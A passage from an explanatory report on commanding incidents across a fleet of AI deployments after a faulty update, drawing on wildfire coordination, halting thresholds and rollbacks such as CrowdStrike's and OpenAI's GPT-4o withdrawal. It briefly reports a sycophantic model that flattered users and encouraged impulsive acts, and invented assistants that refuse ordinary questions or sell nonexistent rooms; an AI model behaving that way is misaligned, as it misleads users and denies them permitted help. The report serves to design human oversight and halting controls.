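nodes at once, where ⌊C/L⌋ is C/L rounded down to a whole number. Suppose that each assistant in the invented fleet, when it can't reach a reviewer, transfers its users to the company's help desk. The fleet has 10,000 conversations a day, or about 10.4 an hour for each node if they are spread evenly. A desk that can take 60 an hour copes with five nodes. The sixth overloads it, and at 02:00 all 40 nodes send about 417 conversations an hour.

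A test with one node would never reveal this limit, so the company has to find out what happens when two nodes take the default together, then ten, then all 40. It can test the small numbers by cutting the connection to a few nodes at a quiet time, and simulate the rest. If the limit is below the size of the fleet, the nodes beyond it need a second default. Their assistants could show a fixed notice and take a message, which uses almost nothing that the nodes share.

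Pulling over has a limit too, though a higher one than stopping in the lane. An elevated road may have no hard shoulder, and a fifth car blocks an exit with room for four. Tang's and Sidley's accounts of China's standard describe requirements for a vehicle model and mention no test in which a whole fleet loses contact at once. A regulator could ask for such a test in the safety documents that manufacturers must submit. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that these documents must already identify the system's risks and the measures that reduce them.

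The rule for leaving a default needs the same test. When a lost connection returns, 100 cars may all request permission to move in the same second and overload the service that has just recovered. If each car instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the requests arrive about six seconds apart on average.

A default can also fail because it depends on the same thing as the service it replaces. Waymo's cars in San Francisco waited at dark junctions for staff who could not keep up, so waiting became less safe as the queue grew. An assistant that has to decide for itself when to stop answering relies on the model that the update may have damaged. In a silent failure, the node would never start its default. The centre therefore needs a way to start the default from outside, and users should then see a fixed notice that the model doesn't write.

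### Dividing the authority

Who should make a decision depends partly on whether it can be undone, how many nodes it affects, and whether there is time to ask the centre. The company should judge the time available against the longest wait for a verdict at 02:00, which is 140 minutes, so "short" in the table means anything under that.

| Can someone undo it? | Nodes affected | Time to decide | Who decides |
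|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One | Any | The node, which records the decision |
| Yes | Many | Short | Any reviewer on duty, who then tells the incident commander |
| Yes | Many | Long | Incident commander |
| No | One | Short | A qualified person on the spot or, if there is none, the node under rules tested in advance |
| No | One | Long | The customer, with a reviewer's advice |
| No | Many | Short | Incident commander, within limits that the review committee has already set |
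| No | Many | Long | Review committee |

The next table applies this to three kinds of node.

| | Medical assistant | Coding agent | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The node decides | Rewording an explanation | Editing its own copy of the code | Braking, changing lanes |
| A person nearby decides | Changing a patient's dose | Deleting customer data | Moving the car by hand for an ambulance |
| The centre decides | Withdrawing a piece of advice everywhere | Cutting all agents' access to a shared system | Closing a district to the fleet |
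| Safe default | Fixed notice with a pharmacist's number and the emergency number | Finish or undo the current step, save the work and stop | Drive clear of traffic and stop |
| Risk if all nodes take it together | Pharmacists' phone lines fill up | No agent is left to write the repair | Stopping places run out |

The medical assistant's hardest cases are urgent and irreversible. Suppose a patient asks at 02:10 whether to take a double dose after missing one. The model may well answer correctly, but at that point neither it nor the company can detect whether the update has affected its answers. The decision goes to a pharmacist on duty, or the patient gets the fixed notice if there isn't one. Some patients will not call and would have been better off with the model's answer. The company should compare that harm with the harm from wrong answers before it chooses the default. It may choose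 a different default for questions about opening hours.

A coding agent's decisions are rarely urgent. It almost never has to delete a database in the middle of the night, so it can wait for the engineer who owns the data. Stopping is dangerous only halfway through a step, for example when the agent has moved half the records from one database to another. The company can also move a decision to a different row of the table. If the agent has to make and check a backup before it deletes anything, someone can undo the deletion, and the agent needs permission less often.

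A robotaxi has to make many irreversible decisions in less than a second, and nobody else can make them for it. Its designers and the review committee can only test its rules beforehand. A qualified person at the scene often has better information than the car or the centre. For example, a firefighter who sees the car blocking an ambulance should be able to move the car without calling anyone.

The number of nodes affected is the easiest of the three answers to get wrong. Every car in a robotaxi fleet has the same rule to stop when the connection is lost, so a lost connection can stop all of them in their lanes, even though each stop looks like a reversible decision about one node. The company should therefore leave each stop to the car but have the review committee decide the rule, because it affects the whole fleet. This is close to Weick's answer to Perrow, with the centre choosing the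 rule in advance and the node applying it alone.

The navy's rule about the flight deck needs a similar adjustment. Any sailor may stop flight operations because aircraft in the air can usually wait or land elsewhere, so a mistaken stop does little harm. An AI company can let its reviewers stop any group of nodes small enough for the default to handle, which in the help-desk example means up to five. To stop more than five, a reviewer would need the commander's agreement or a default that doesn't use the help desk.

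## Commanding many incidents that compete for the same people

One incident commander is enough for a single cluster. But if the 40 failures at 02:00 have several causes, there will be several commanders, and they will soon want the same specialists. American firefighters have faced this problem for decades, and it shaped their Incident Command System.

### The Incident Command System

Google's handbook dates the Incident Command System to 1968, but most histories trace it to the California fires of autumn 1970, which killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. Crews from federal, state and local agencies used different radio frequencies, job titles and words for equipment. "Tanker" meant a water lorry to some crews and an aircraft to others. Nobody had the authority to set priorities among the fires. Congress then funded a joint programme called FIRESCOPE, which developed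 this system for commanding a single incident and another for coordinating several. In 2003 President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to adopt a national version and to make its adoption a condition of their emergency-preparedness grants.

The command system has four main rules. One person commands each incident, and everyone else reports to exactly one supervisor. Everyone uses the same terms. Each supervisor's span of control, meaning the number of people they direct, is three to seven, with five as the usual target. The organisation grows in modules, so the commander does everything at first and opens separate sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance only when the work requires them. Chapman, in posts for Great Circle, compares a burning dumpster, which one officer and a crew of three or four can handle, with an apartment fire that needs engine, rescue and ambulance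 crews on several floors. Firefighters practise changing from one structure to the other before they need to.

### Forty incidents at a span of five

Suppose the invented company opened 40 separate incidents at 02:00, each with its own commander. If each supervisor can oversee at most five people, the 40 commanders need eight supervisors, those eight need two above them, and those two need one. That makes 51 people, but only six are on duty.

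Each layer of supervisors delays urgent messages, but layers also let the person at the top hear about the whole fleet sooner. Suppose 40 commanders report to eight supervisors, who report to two others, who report to the top person. If a report takes two minutes and each supervisor hears reports one at a time, the eight need 10 minutes to hear five reports each, the two need 8 minutes to hear four each, and the top person needs 4 minutes to hear two. The top person therefore has a picture of the whole fleet after 22 minutes, whereas hearing all 40 commanders directly would take 80. But an urgent message has to pass through three handovers instead of one. If each layer takes reports only every 30 minutes, on different schedules, the message waits an average of 15 minutes at each handover, or 45 in all.

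Each layer also loses detail. If every report is 200 words long, a commander can write 200 words about one incident, the first supervisor can write 40 about each of five, and the next can write 10 about each of 20. From ten words, the top person can learn that the pharmacy's assistant is refusing questions, but probably not which ones.

The table compares different spans. Its last column assumes that a supervisor who condenses reports has an 80% chance of keeping any given detail.

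| Span of control | Supervisors in each layer | Total supervisors | Minutes until the top person has the full picture | Chance that a detail reaches the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14, 5, 2, 1 | 22 | 22 | 51% |
| 5 | 8, 2, 1 | 11 | 22 | 64% |
| 7 | 6, 1 | 7 | 26 | 80% |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 100% |

Layers also separate people who need to compare notes. With a span of five, two nodes with the same fault have a 10% chance of sharing a first-level supervisor. About half the time, their only common supervisor is the one at the top. The company should therefore group related tickets before it builds a hierarchy. If the 40 tickets reduce to five incidents, one supervisor can cover them all.

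### Who decides what

Emergency managers distinguish three arrangements beyond a single commander. Unified command is for one incident over which several organisations have authority. Area command is for several incidents, each of which keeps its own commander. A multiagency coordination group brings together the organisations that own the scarce people and equipment.

| Body | Members | What it decides | Example in the fleet |
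|---|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | One person | Aims and methods for one incident | Whether to switch off the hotel's assistant |
| Unified command | A leader from each organisation with authority over the incident | A joint plan for that incident | When the pharmacy's help line can return |
| Area command | An area commander and a small staff | Priorities among incidents, and who gets scarce people | Whether a specialist helps the pharmacy or the hotel first |
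| Multiagency coordination group | Senior officials of the organisations that own the resources | Shares and priorities across organisations or regions | Whether the cloud provider lends engineers to the company or to another client |

In the standard system, incident commanders report to the area commander. A coordination group is outside the chain of command, so it can send a crew to a fire but can't tell the crew how to fight it.

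### How US wildfire agencies share crews

The National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group allocates firefighting resources among the regions of the United States. Its four voting members represent the state foresters, the Forest Service, the Fire Administration and the Wildland Fire Service. The group's operating plan (National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group, 2026) requires a quorum of three and consensus, though a member can record a concern and still consent. Members can also vote by text message on committing resources. If staff can't reach a member in the time allowed, the group counts that member as approving. This stops an absent member from blocking an urgent decision, but it also means the group can count a member as approving who never read the message.

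The group sets a national preparedness level from 1 to 5. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Objectives, Policy and Scope of Operation* (2026) describes how control over resources moves to the national group as the level rises.

| Level | Situation | What the national group controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regions manage with little or no outside help | Little directly; a coordination centre allocates resources by agreed criteria |
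| 2 | Some regions may need national support | As at level 1, with regular meetings |
| 3 | Several regions have major incidents and need crews from elsewhere | Assignments of the more highly qualified crews |
| 4 | Fires compete for resources of all types | All assignments of crews and of teams that manage complex fires |
| 5 | National resources are fully committed | Extensions of those teams' assignments and, if necessary, all firefighting resources |

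The *Daily Ops Briefing* (2026) from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, puts level 4 at 60% of the nation's firefighting resources committed and level 5 at 80%. Only the allocation of resources moves up to the national group, and the commander at each fire still decides how to fight it. This is compatible with the high-reliability researchers' advice to leave such judgements to whoever knows most.

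The U.S. wildfire preparedness level rose to 5, the highest, on 18 July 2026. The country then had 73 uncontained large fires and 17,683 people working on active incidents (Tsui, 2026, *U.S. raises wildfire preparedness to highest level as fires strain national resources*). By 18 August, fires had burned 7.3 million acres, compared with an average of 4.3 million by that date (Rahim, 2026, *Firefighting resources are ‘critically low’ in record fire year*).

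The national preparedness level fell to 4 on 4 September, although My Radio Place's *National Preparedness Level Drops from 5 to 4* reports 77 large fires and 18,400 people that day, more than when the level rose. The weather was improving, and the group sets the level mainly by what resources are available. An AI company could likewise base its alert levels on how many reviewers are free instead of how many incidents are open.

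Teams able to run a large fire were especially scarce. The country had 38 complex incident management teams, each with at least 24 people. A team normally works for 14 days and is then unavailable for seven, so only about 25 can work at once over a long season. By 18 July, 22 were already at work. On 14 August, the National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group's *Availability of Interagency CIMTs at PL 5* (2026) reported periods with one or no teams available. The group had not refused any request for a team, but some teams had arrived late or stayed longer than planned. The group also allowed teams to return after four days' rest, which would let about 29 work at once but risk more fatigue. Fire experts told Rahim that job cuts in 2025 had removed many experienced managers. The administration considers the workforce adequate.

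A fire commander who needs a crew asks a local dispatch centre. If that centre can't supply one, it passes the request to one of ten regional centres, which can pass it on to the national centre. The national centre must return any request it can't fill within 48 hours, marked "unable to fill", so the commander can change the plan instead of waiting. The invented company needs the same kind of explicit refusal, but within minutes.

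The agencies also decide openly what to stop doing. The National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group limited repairs of firefighting damage to the most critical jobs in *Limiting Suppression Repair Work* (2026). In July, the group also asked busy regions to consider forming "surge packages", groups of resources that move from fire to fire for short, important tasks, in *Management of Suppression Resources at National Preparedness Level 5* (2026). A software company could do this by having two specialists spend 20 minutes on each incident in turn.

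### Ranking the fires

The national rules put protecting human life first. After that, the group considers communities, infrastructure and natural resources, the ability to respond to new fires, cost, and the aims of each agency. New fires get crews before existing ones, and regions hold some crews back for this purpose. This is because the first response controls 97% to 99% of US wildfires, according to Nguyen, Belval and colleagues in *A historical analysis of factors driving the daily prioritization of wildland fires*.

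Regional groups need something more precise to rank individual fires. California uses 12 criteria worth up to five points each.

| Category | Criteria | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Life and safety | Evacuations, road closures, fire behaviour and weather | 15 |
| Property | Structures, community, infrastructure | 15 |
| Resources | Cultural, natural, commercial, wider economic effects | 20 |
| Complexity and duration | Fire size or number of incidents, time to containment | 10 |

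Adding up points can contradict the rule that life comes first. Suppose a small fire near a village has evacuations in progress (5), a closed state road (3), extreme weather (4), a few threatened houses (2), a slight threat to the community (1), a small area (1) and containment expected within three days (5), for a total of 21. A huge forest fire with nobody nearby gets 4 for weather, 18 for the four kinds of resources, 5 for size and 1 for its distant containment date. Its total is 28, so it ranks higher. California's managers may depart from the points, and presumably would here. An AI company could avoid the problem by ranking incidents by danger to people first and using points only to break ties.

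Nguyen and colleagues wrote a program that applied California's rules for ranking fires to 4,671 daily fire records from 2016 to 2020. On days with at least three fires, the program ranked 71% of them within one and a half places of where the managers had. Threatened structures, fire size and evacuations were the best predictors of rank. Some of the largest disagreements came from errors in the program, which in one case gave no points for threatened tribal lands because the report contained none of the program's keywords. The study shows that managers mostly follow their rules, but it didn't test whether those rules lead to less damage.

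The California points mainly measure how bad a fire is, but another crew may not do the most good at the worst fire. Only the containment criterion, worth 5 of the 60 points, favours fires that crews can finish soon. Suppose the pharmacy has already switched off its assistant and its staff are coping, while the hotel's assistant is still selling rooms that don't exist. The pharmacy's incident may have the higher severity level, but a specialist with a spare hour can prevent more harm at the hotel.

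### Area command at Slack

Chapman gives responders three choices when incidents interfere with each other. They can leave the incidents separate if one can wait, or if the commanders can settle the conflict in a short conversation. They can combine incidents that share a cause, though Chapman warned earlier against merging too quickly. Or they can keep the incidents separate and add an area command above them.

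In Chapman's account for Great Circle, Slack needed an area command about twice a year, usually for about an hour. The incidents generally conflicted over the system that deploys new code. Some repairs were risky enough to need this system to themselves for a couple of hours, and releasing two of them together was dangerous because withdrawing one could disrupt the other. Two commanders could almost always agree on an order, but three would each argue for their own incident, and nobody knew enough about the others to compare them.

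The area commander was usually Chapman or another senior member of the incident programme, who opened a separate incident with its own number and chat channel and spoke to one representative from each response. The area commander decided which repair went first and whether to move a person needed by more than one incident, sometimes accepting a worse result in one incident to help another. The area commander had no technical role, and incident commanders never sent their technical leads as representatives. The area command closed as soon as the conflict was over, often well before the incidents ended.

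Severity alone is a poor guide to the order of repairs. Suppose repair A takes two hours and its fault harms 60 people an hour, while repair B takes half an hour and its fault harms 20 an hour. If A goes first, its fault harms 120 people and B's harms 50, for a total of 170. If B goes first, the total is 10 + 150 = 160, although A is the more severe incident. When each fault does harm at a constant rate *h* and its repair takes time *t*, the total is lowest if the repair with the highest *h/t* goes first, but each commander knows this ratio only for their own incident.

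The harm from an incident can change over time, however. In one of Chapman's examples, a SEV-2 backlog would, in a few hours, cause worse failures than either of two open SEV-1 incidents. An area commander therefore needs a forecast for each incident as well as its current severity.

Chapman's account describes one company, and Chapman now sells advice on this subject. It shows that the arrangement is practical, but doesn't compare it with what would have happened otherwise. The invented company could copy the arrangement with little effort. Commanders who can't agree within five minutes could call a duty manager, who would act as area commander so that all six reviewers can keep working.

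### Datadog's outage of 8 March 2023

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other companies' systems, had an outage in which one cause required dozens of different repairs. At 06:00 UTC, an automatic update to systemd, a basic part of Linux, began disabling machines in several regions and on several cloud providers. Datadog had built each region as a separate system, and its responders didn't know that anything could change all of them at once.

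Monitors alerted two Datadog teams at 06:08, according to the company's account of its response, *2023-03-08 incident* (de Vesine, 2023). One team assumed the fault was local. The other recognised a wider failure, but the outage was also disrupting Datadog's incident software, so opening a major incident took about ten minutes. A commander joined at 06:23 and divided the work between finding out what customers were experiencing and looking for the cause.

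More than 50 engineers joined within the first hour, many without being paged, and mostly organised themselves by product. The response eventually grew to between 500 and 750 engineers in almost 100 workstreams, which were small teams with separate tasks. That averages five to eight people per workstream, close to the traditional span of control, although the engineers worked in shifts. The main commander appointed workstream leads as sub-commanders and limited everyone's shifts to eight hours. The company-wide response lasted nearly 48 hours.

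Several things strained this structure. Datadog had never trained people as sub-commanders, and some didn't fully understand the job. The outage had disabled much of the company's own monitoring. Customers sent about 25 times as many support requests as usual in the first 12 hours, and support staff couldn't always find out what engineers had repaired. Staff improvised spreadsheets to track progress, and an executive briefed the support teams about every 40 minutes. The communications lead checked with the workstream leads every hour, which would have left 36 seconds for each workstream if all 100 had been open at once.

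By 08:00, engineers had confirmed that the failure was no longer spreading, but they didn't identify the update as the trigger until 11:36. They couldn't repair every region with one set of actions, and restoring the infrastructure took until 18:00 in the main European region and 19:00 in the main American one. Although the invented company's 40 nodes failed together, they may recover at different times.

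De Vesine credits regular training, practice on smaller incidents and a blame-free culture for how well the response scaled up. This is Datadog's assessment of itself, but the account also openly describes what went wrong.

### Evidence and criticism

The research on incident command consists mostly of case studies. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied a large California fire department in *The Incident Command System* (2001) and found it more flexible than the formal chart suggests. Commanders added and removed parts of the structure as a fire changed, and people switched roles. Authority could move to a junior person with the right expertise. If a plan failed, crews could withdraw and reorganise around a new one. Firefighters also improvised, within limits they had learned in training.

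Responders to a large disaster often lack the shared training and experience that those firefighters had. Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre examined how federal search and rescue teams used the system in nine disasters. They concluded in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006) that the system works best when people already belong to a community and face familiar tasks. It worked less well when strangers and newly formed groups had to cooperate, so they doubted that a national mandate would achieve its aims.

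Laura Maguire, who studies how engineers handle software failures, criticised the commander's role in a 2019 article for ACM Queue. A commander has to follow the technical details and direct people at the same time. As an incident speeds up, both jobs grow and the commander becomes a bottleneck. Bringing in help also adds work, because someone has to find the right person, wait for a reply, arrange access and explain what has happened. Experienced responders often move to private channels where they can think, but everyone else loses track of their progress.

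If the invented company calls in 12 colleagues and one reviewer briefs them separately for five minutes each, the last colleague starts after an hour, and the reviewer could have handled three cases in that time. Briefing all 12 together takes five minutes. Those who arrive later can read a summary.

In *An Organizational Response to Incidents*, Maguire (2023) proposed relying more on "followship", in which responders anticipate what others need, announce what they are about to do, and read the record before asking for a briefing. This reduces the commander's work, but it relies on experienced people who understand each other, so strangers would probably find it hard.

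Supporters of incident command can reply that a commander who becomes a bottleneck should have delegated sooner. Chapman recommends splitting the response into named workstreams once there are about eight to ten active responders. Each workstream gets a lead and a visible channel, and a separate technical lead connects their findings while the commander deals with everyone outside the response. This formalizes the small groups that Maguire observed. The two sides still disagree, mainly about whether one person should connect the groups or the responders should do it themselves. Datadog did some of both, but neither Maguire nor Chapman offers measurements comparing the two.

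Training can partly answer the objection about strangers, at least inside one company. Datadog's engineers train before they go on call and again every six months. But the staff of the 40 customers may never have worked with the company's commander or learned the company's terms. Most customers need only a named contact who can tell them what is happening. The pharmacy has its own authority over patients' safety, so its manager belongs in a unified command and should rehearse with the company beforehand.

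## Stopping or rolling back every deployment

If the evidence points to the 02:00 update, the commander can act on all 40 nodes at once instead of waiting for 40 reviews. But the order "halt the fleet" is too vague, because it could mean any of five actions, which need different tools and cut off service to different people.

| Action | What it needs | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze updates | A switch that covers every route by which changes reach the nodes, including settings | Nobody at once, but customers wait longer for new features and security fixes |
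| Restrict a function | A filter or permission setting outside the model | Users of that function, and anyone the filter blocks by mistake |
| Revert to an earlier version | A saved copy of that version, with settings and data that match it | Customers who rely on the newer features |
| Switch to a fallback | A second model, or staff with enough capacity | Users who need something the fallback can't do |
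| Shut down | A control that works even if the node doesn't respond | Everyone |

A freeze is the least disruptive option, but it only stops a fault from spreading. The FAA stopped installing new routers after a newly installed one overwhelmed its network on 13 November 2026 (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*). A freeze also needs an exception for the repair, which is often itself an update.

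A company can restrict a model only if it can tell which uses to block. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

Shutting down a deployment can take hours. The US government's order to suspend access reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it kept getting answers until 9:59 p.m. Willison's *13th June 2026* (2026) records the error message that followed, which recommended an older model, Opus 4.8. Users had to switch to this fallback themselves.

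Reverting is harder when the new version has changed the data it uses. If the update altered how the hotel's assistant stores bookings, the old version may not be able to read them. Reverting also does not undo what the assistant has already done, such as selling rooms that don't exist.

### The halting threshold

The company should halt when

p × B > C

where p is the probability of a serious shared fault, B is the harm that halting would prevent if the fault is real, and C is the cost of halting. Dividing by B gives the threshold p > C/B. If an hour's halt costs $100,000 and an hour of a real fault costs $2 million, the company should halt above 5%.

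Forty reports in a minute put p far above the 5% threshold. Three reports in an hour are a closer case. As calculated earlier, such an alarm is genuine about three times in four if β = 0.1 and one time in five if β = 0.01. Both probabilities are above the threshold, so if a shared fault would be serious, the company should halt even though it doesn't know its β.

B includes only harm that a halt can still prevent. If the fault has already done 90% of its damage, an hour's halt prevents $200,000 instead of $2 million, and the threshold rises to 50%.

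The rule also compares halting only with doing nothing, although a cheaper action may be available. Suppose that switching off one function costs $10,000 an hour and prevents 80% of the harm. This is worth doing once p passes 0.6%, and it is better than a full halt until p reaches 22.5%. A company that used only the 5% threshold would therefore shut down the whole fleet when p was between 5% and 22.5%, even though switching off one function would be the better choice.

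### Where the rule misleads

The harm estimate is usually a guess, and guessing a middle value gives the wrong threshold. Suppose an hour of the fault would cost either $0.5 million or $8 million, with equal probability. Someone who picks $2 million as a reasonable middle value gets a threshold of 5%, but the average is $4.25 million, which gives 2.4%. Using the average rightly gives the severe case its full weight, but it also makes the rule easy to abuse. A person who assumes even a 1% chance of $1 billion in harm can justify a halt at almost any p.

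The disruption from a halt often continues after the halt ends. The FAA's network failure led to a nationwide ban on departures that lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) reported that cancellations continued the next day, and Airways Magazine's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop; Duffy Cites Legacy Network Problems* reported that recovery depended on flight crews. Richardson put the total at nearly 20,000 cancelled flights. The outage would have disrupted some of these flights even without the ban.

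Suppose each restart costs the invented company $300,000, on top of $100,000 for every hour of the halt. A 20-minute halt then costs $333,000 and prevents $667,000 of harm if the fault is real, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of a real fault is above 50%. An eight-hour halt costs $1.1 million and prevents $16 million, which lowers the threshold to 7%. A high restart cost therefore makes short precautionary halts the hardest to justify. The hourly cost can also rise sharply, for instance if all 40 nodes transfer their users to a help desk that can serve only five.

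A halt at exactly the threshold will be a false alarm 19 times out of 20. In the invented fleet, two reports within an hour would justify a halt. If β = 0.1, about 23 such pairs occur by chance each year, alongside 1.8 genuine fleet-wide failures. The company would therefore halt about 25 times a year, and roughly 7% of those halts would be for genuine failures.

Waiting is much better here. A fault like the one at 02:00 produces a third report within seconds. An extra minute of a real fault costs $33,000, so at a 7% chance of a real fault, waiting a minute costs $2,300 on average. The simple rule leaves out the option of waiting for evidence, which is valuable when evidence arrives quickly but much less so for a silent fault that users may not report for days.

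Frequent false alarms may also make the control less effective. If one more of the 40 customers found a way around it after each false alarm, a real halt would reach only 21 nodes after 19 false alarms.

### The Airbus A320 action of November 2025

An Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) identifies the flight as probably a JetBlue service from Cancún to Newark on 30 October. The autopilot stayed on and the rest of the flight was uneventful. But Airbus (2025) found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data essential to the flight controls, and on 28 November it told airlines to act.

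The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the action compulsory the same day. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) ordered airlines to replace version L104 of a flight-control computer with version L103+ before an affected aircraft's first flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November. Airlines could still fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to get it to a workshop.

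The evidence was limited to one event, and Airbus's preliminary assessment was that the computer was only a "possible contributing factor". But in the worst case, the fault could move the elevators, the control surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down, far enough to cause structural failure.

The repair was also cheap. ch-aviation (2025) reported that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, although it understood that older aircraft needed new hardware. In the United States, about 550 of 2,007 registered aircraft might need work. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour, or $255, for each. This estimate excludes parts and cancelled flights, but with B so large and C fairly small, even a low p justified the action.

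Regulators let the rest of the A320 family keep flying because they knew which aircraft had the suspect computer. Airbus (2025) reported that, of around 6,000 aircraft that might have needed the change, fewer than 100 were still waiting for it on 1 December. Repairing most of the fleet took three days, whereas finding the likely cause took four weeks if the JetBlue flight prompted the search.

An AI company can copy this only if it knows which version each node runs. It may also find p harder to estimate, because the same model can produce a fault on one request and not on the next.

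### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI had far more evidence when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025, but much of it was misleading. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

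OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of a rollback. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

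Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the release or the withdrawal. The company could have stopped the update more easily before release. Its automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy. It relied on the test results and user feedback, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

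The halting rule would have favoured the testers. Delaying an update does little harm when users can keep a version that works, so the threshold for halting is low, and a few experts' unease may be enough to exceed it. But this is easier to see afterwards. If testers feel slightly uneasy about most updates, a company that delayed whenever they did would release very little.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

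CrowdStrike, a security company, halted a bad update much faster than Airbus or OpenAI did, but millions of computers had already crashed. The company released new threat-detection settings for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew them at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that first connected after 05:27 were unaffected. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed in those 78 minutes, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported that they were stuck restarting over and over.

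Withdrawing the file couldn't repair these machines. CrowdStrike's software loads early in start-up, so a computer could crash again before it received a correction. Technicians had to start many of the machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days later.

The withdrawal was still right, because it had almost no downside and protected every computer that had been switched off. But before relying on a rapid halt, a company should check whether a broken system can still receive instructions. An AI agent that has lost its network settings can't receive them, nor can a robotaxi whose communication software has crashed.

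CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the software. One required 21 inputs, but the other supplied only 20. Earlier settings had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. The new settings called for a specific value, and the software crashed when it tried to read the missing input. Four earlier sets of settings had worked, which was partly why CrowdStrike trusted the fifth release.

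CrowdStrike's customers could keep its main software one or two versions behind, but this could not have protected them because detection settings arrived by another route that they did not control. A freeze that covers new models but not prompts, filters or settings would leave the invented company with the same gap.

### Bringing the fleet back in stages

CrowdStrike now releases these settings in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. After each stage, engineers collect data for a set time before they widen the release or reverse it. Customers can also choose when and where to accept the settings.

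The same method works for a return to service. Suppose the invented company has reverted the update and wants to reopen its 40 nodes. It could open two for a one-hour trial, at a cost of $95,000 for keeping the other 38 closed. If an hour of live use is enough to expose a failed repair, the trial would limit the harm from one to $100,000 at two nodes, instead of $2 million across the fleet. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the repair has failed is above 5%, the same threshold as for the halt.

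A trial is less useful if it misses faults. If an hour at two nodes would reveal a failed repair only half the time, the threshold rises to about 11%. Two nodes handle about 21 conversations an hour. In that hour, a fault that affects one conversation in ten has an 89% chance of appearing, but one that affects one in a hundred has only a 19% chance. Seeing the rarer fault with 95% confidence takes about 300 conversations, or more than 14 hours at two nodes. Replaying stored conversations in a test copy is faster, but it can't show how users will react.

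Reopening the hotel's node first limits the harm from mistakes, but an hour without problems there doesn't show that the pharmacy's assistant has stopped refusing ordinary questions. The company could also reopen the pharmacy's node, with a pharmacist approving every answer, and combine those results with the hotel's.

Someone should write down the criteria for widening before the first node reopens. For the invented fleet they might be:

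- The original fault has not returned in 300 live or replayed conversations.
- No reviewer has found a new serious fault.
- A person who knows the customer's work has read a sample of the answers and has no unresolved objection.
- The next group's fallback is ready in case the company has to close it again.

The third criterion is a response to the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, but those users' approval was a poor measure of whether the model was behaving well. A small initial rollout doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing, and neither do formal statistical stopping rules.

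Reopening also creates a surge. The fleet normally has 417 conversations an hour. If it closes for three hours and half the users who were turned away come back, 625 extra conversations are waiting when it reopens. With capacity for 600 an hour, the time needed to clear the backlog is

backlog / (capacity − normal demand) = 625 / (600 − 417) ≈ 3.4 hours

Clearing the backlog would take almost 19 hours with capacity for 450 an hour, and it would never clear with capacity for 417. The company should therefore restore its servers before it readmits users, limit how many enter at once, and make programs wait longer after each failed attempt to reconnect. The random delays described for robotaxis spread out the first requests but don't reduce the total.

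Anthropic also restored its two models gradually. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. For the first week, many subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic gave no reason for this cap, which may have been about price, but such a cap also limits load. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the technique behind the government's order in over 99% of cases. The filter also flagged more harmless coding requests, so the service was slightly worse for some users than before.

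### Who may stop the fleet, and who may restart it

One on-call reviewer should be able to stop all 40 nodes, as long as users then see the fixed notice and don't overload the help desk. Waiting 20 minutes for a second person's approval costs $667,000 if the fault is real, while a mistaken 20-minute halt costs $333,000, even with the high restart cost assumed above.

Suppose three people are available, and each recognises a real fault 90% of the time and sees a fault where there is none 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the choice of rule makes a large difference.

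| Rule for stopping | Real faults left running | False alarms that stop the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three may stop it | 0.1% | 14% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three reviewers to approve a restart applies the first rule again, because any one of them can keep the fleet shut down. If their errors were independent, a failed repair would get past all three only 0.1% of the time, but at least one would needlessly block a good repair 14% of the time. In practice they will look at the same charts and talk to each other, so their errors will overlap and a second or third opinion will add less protection.

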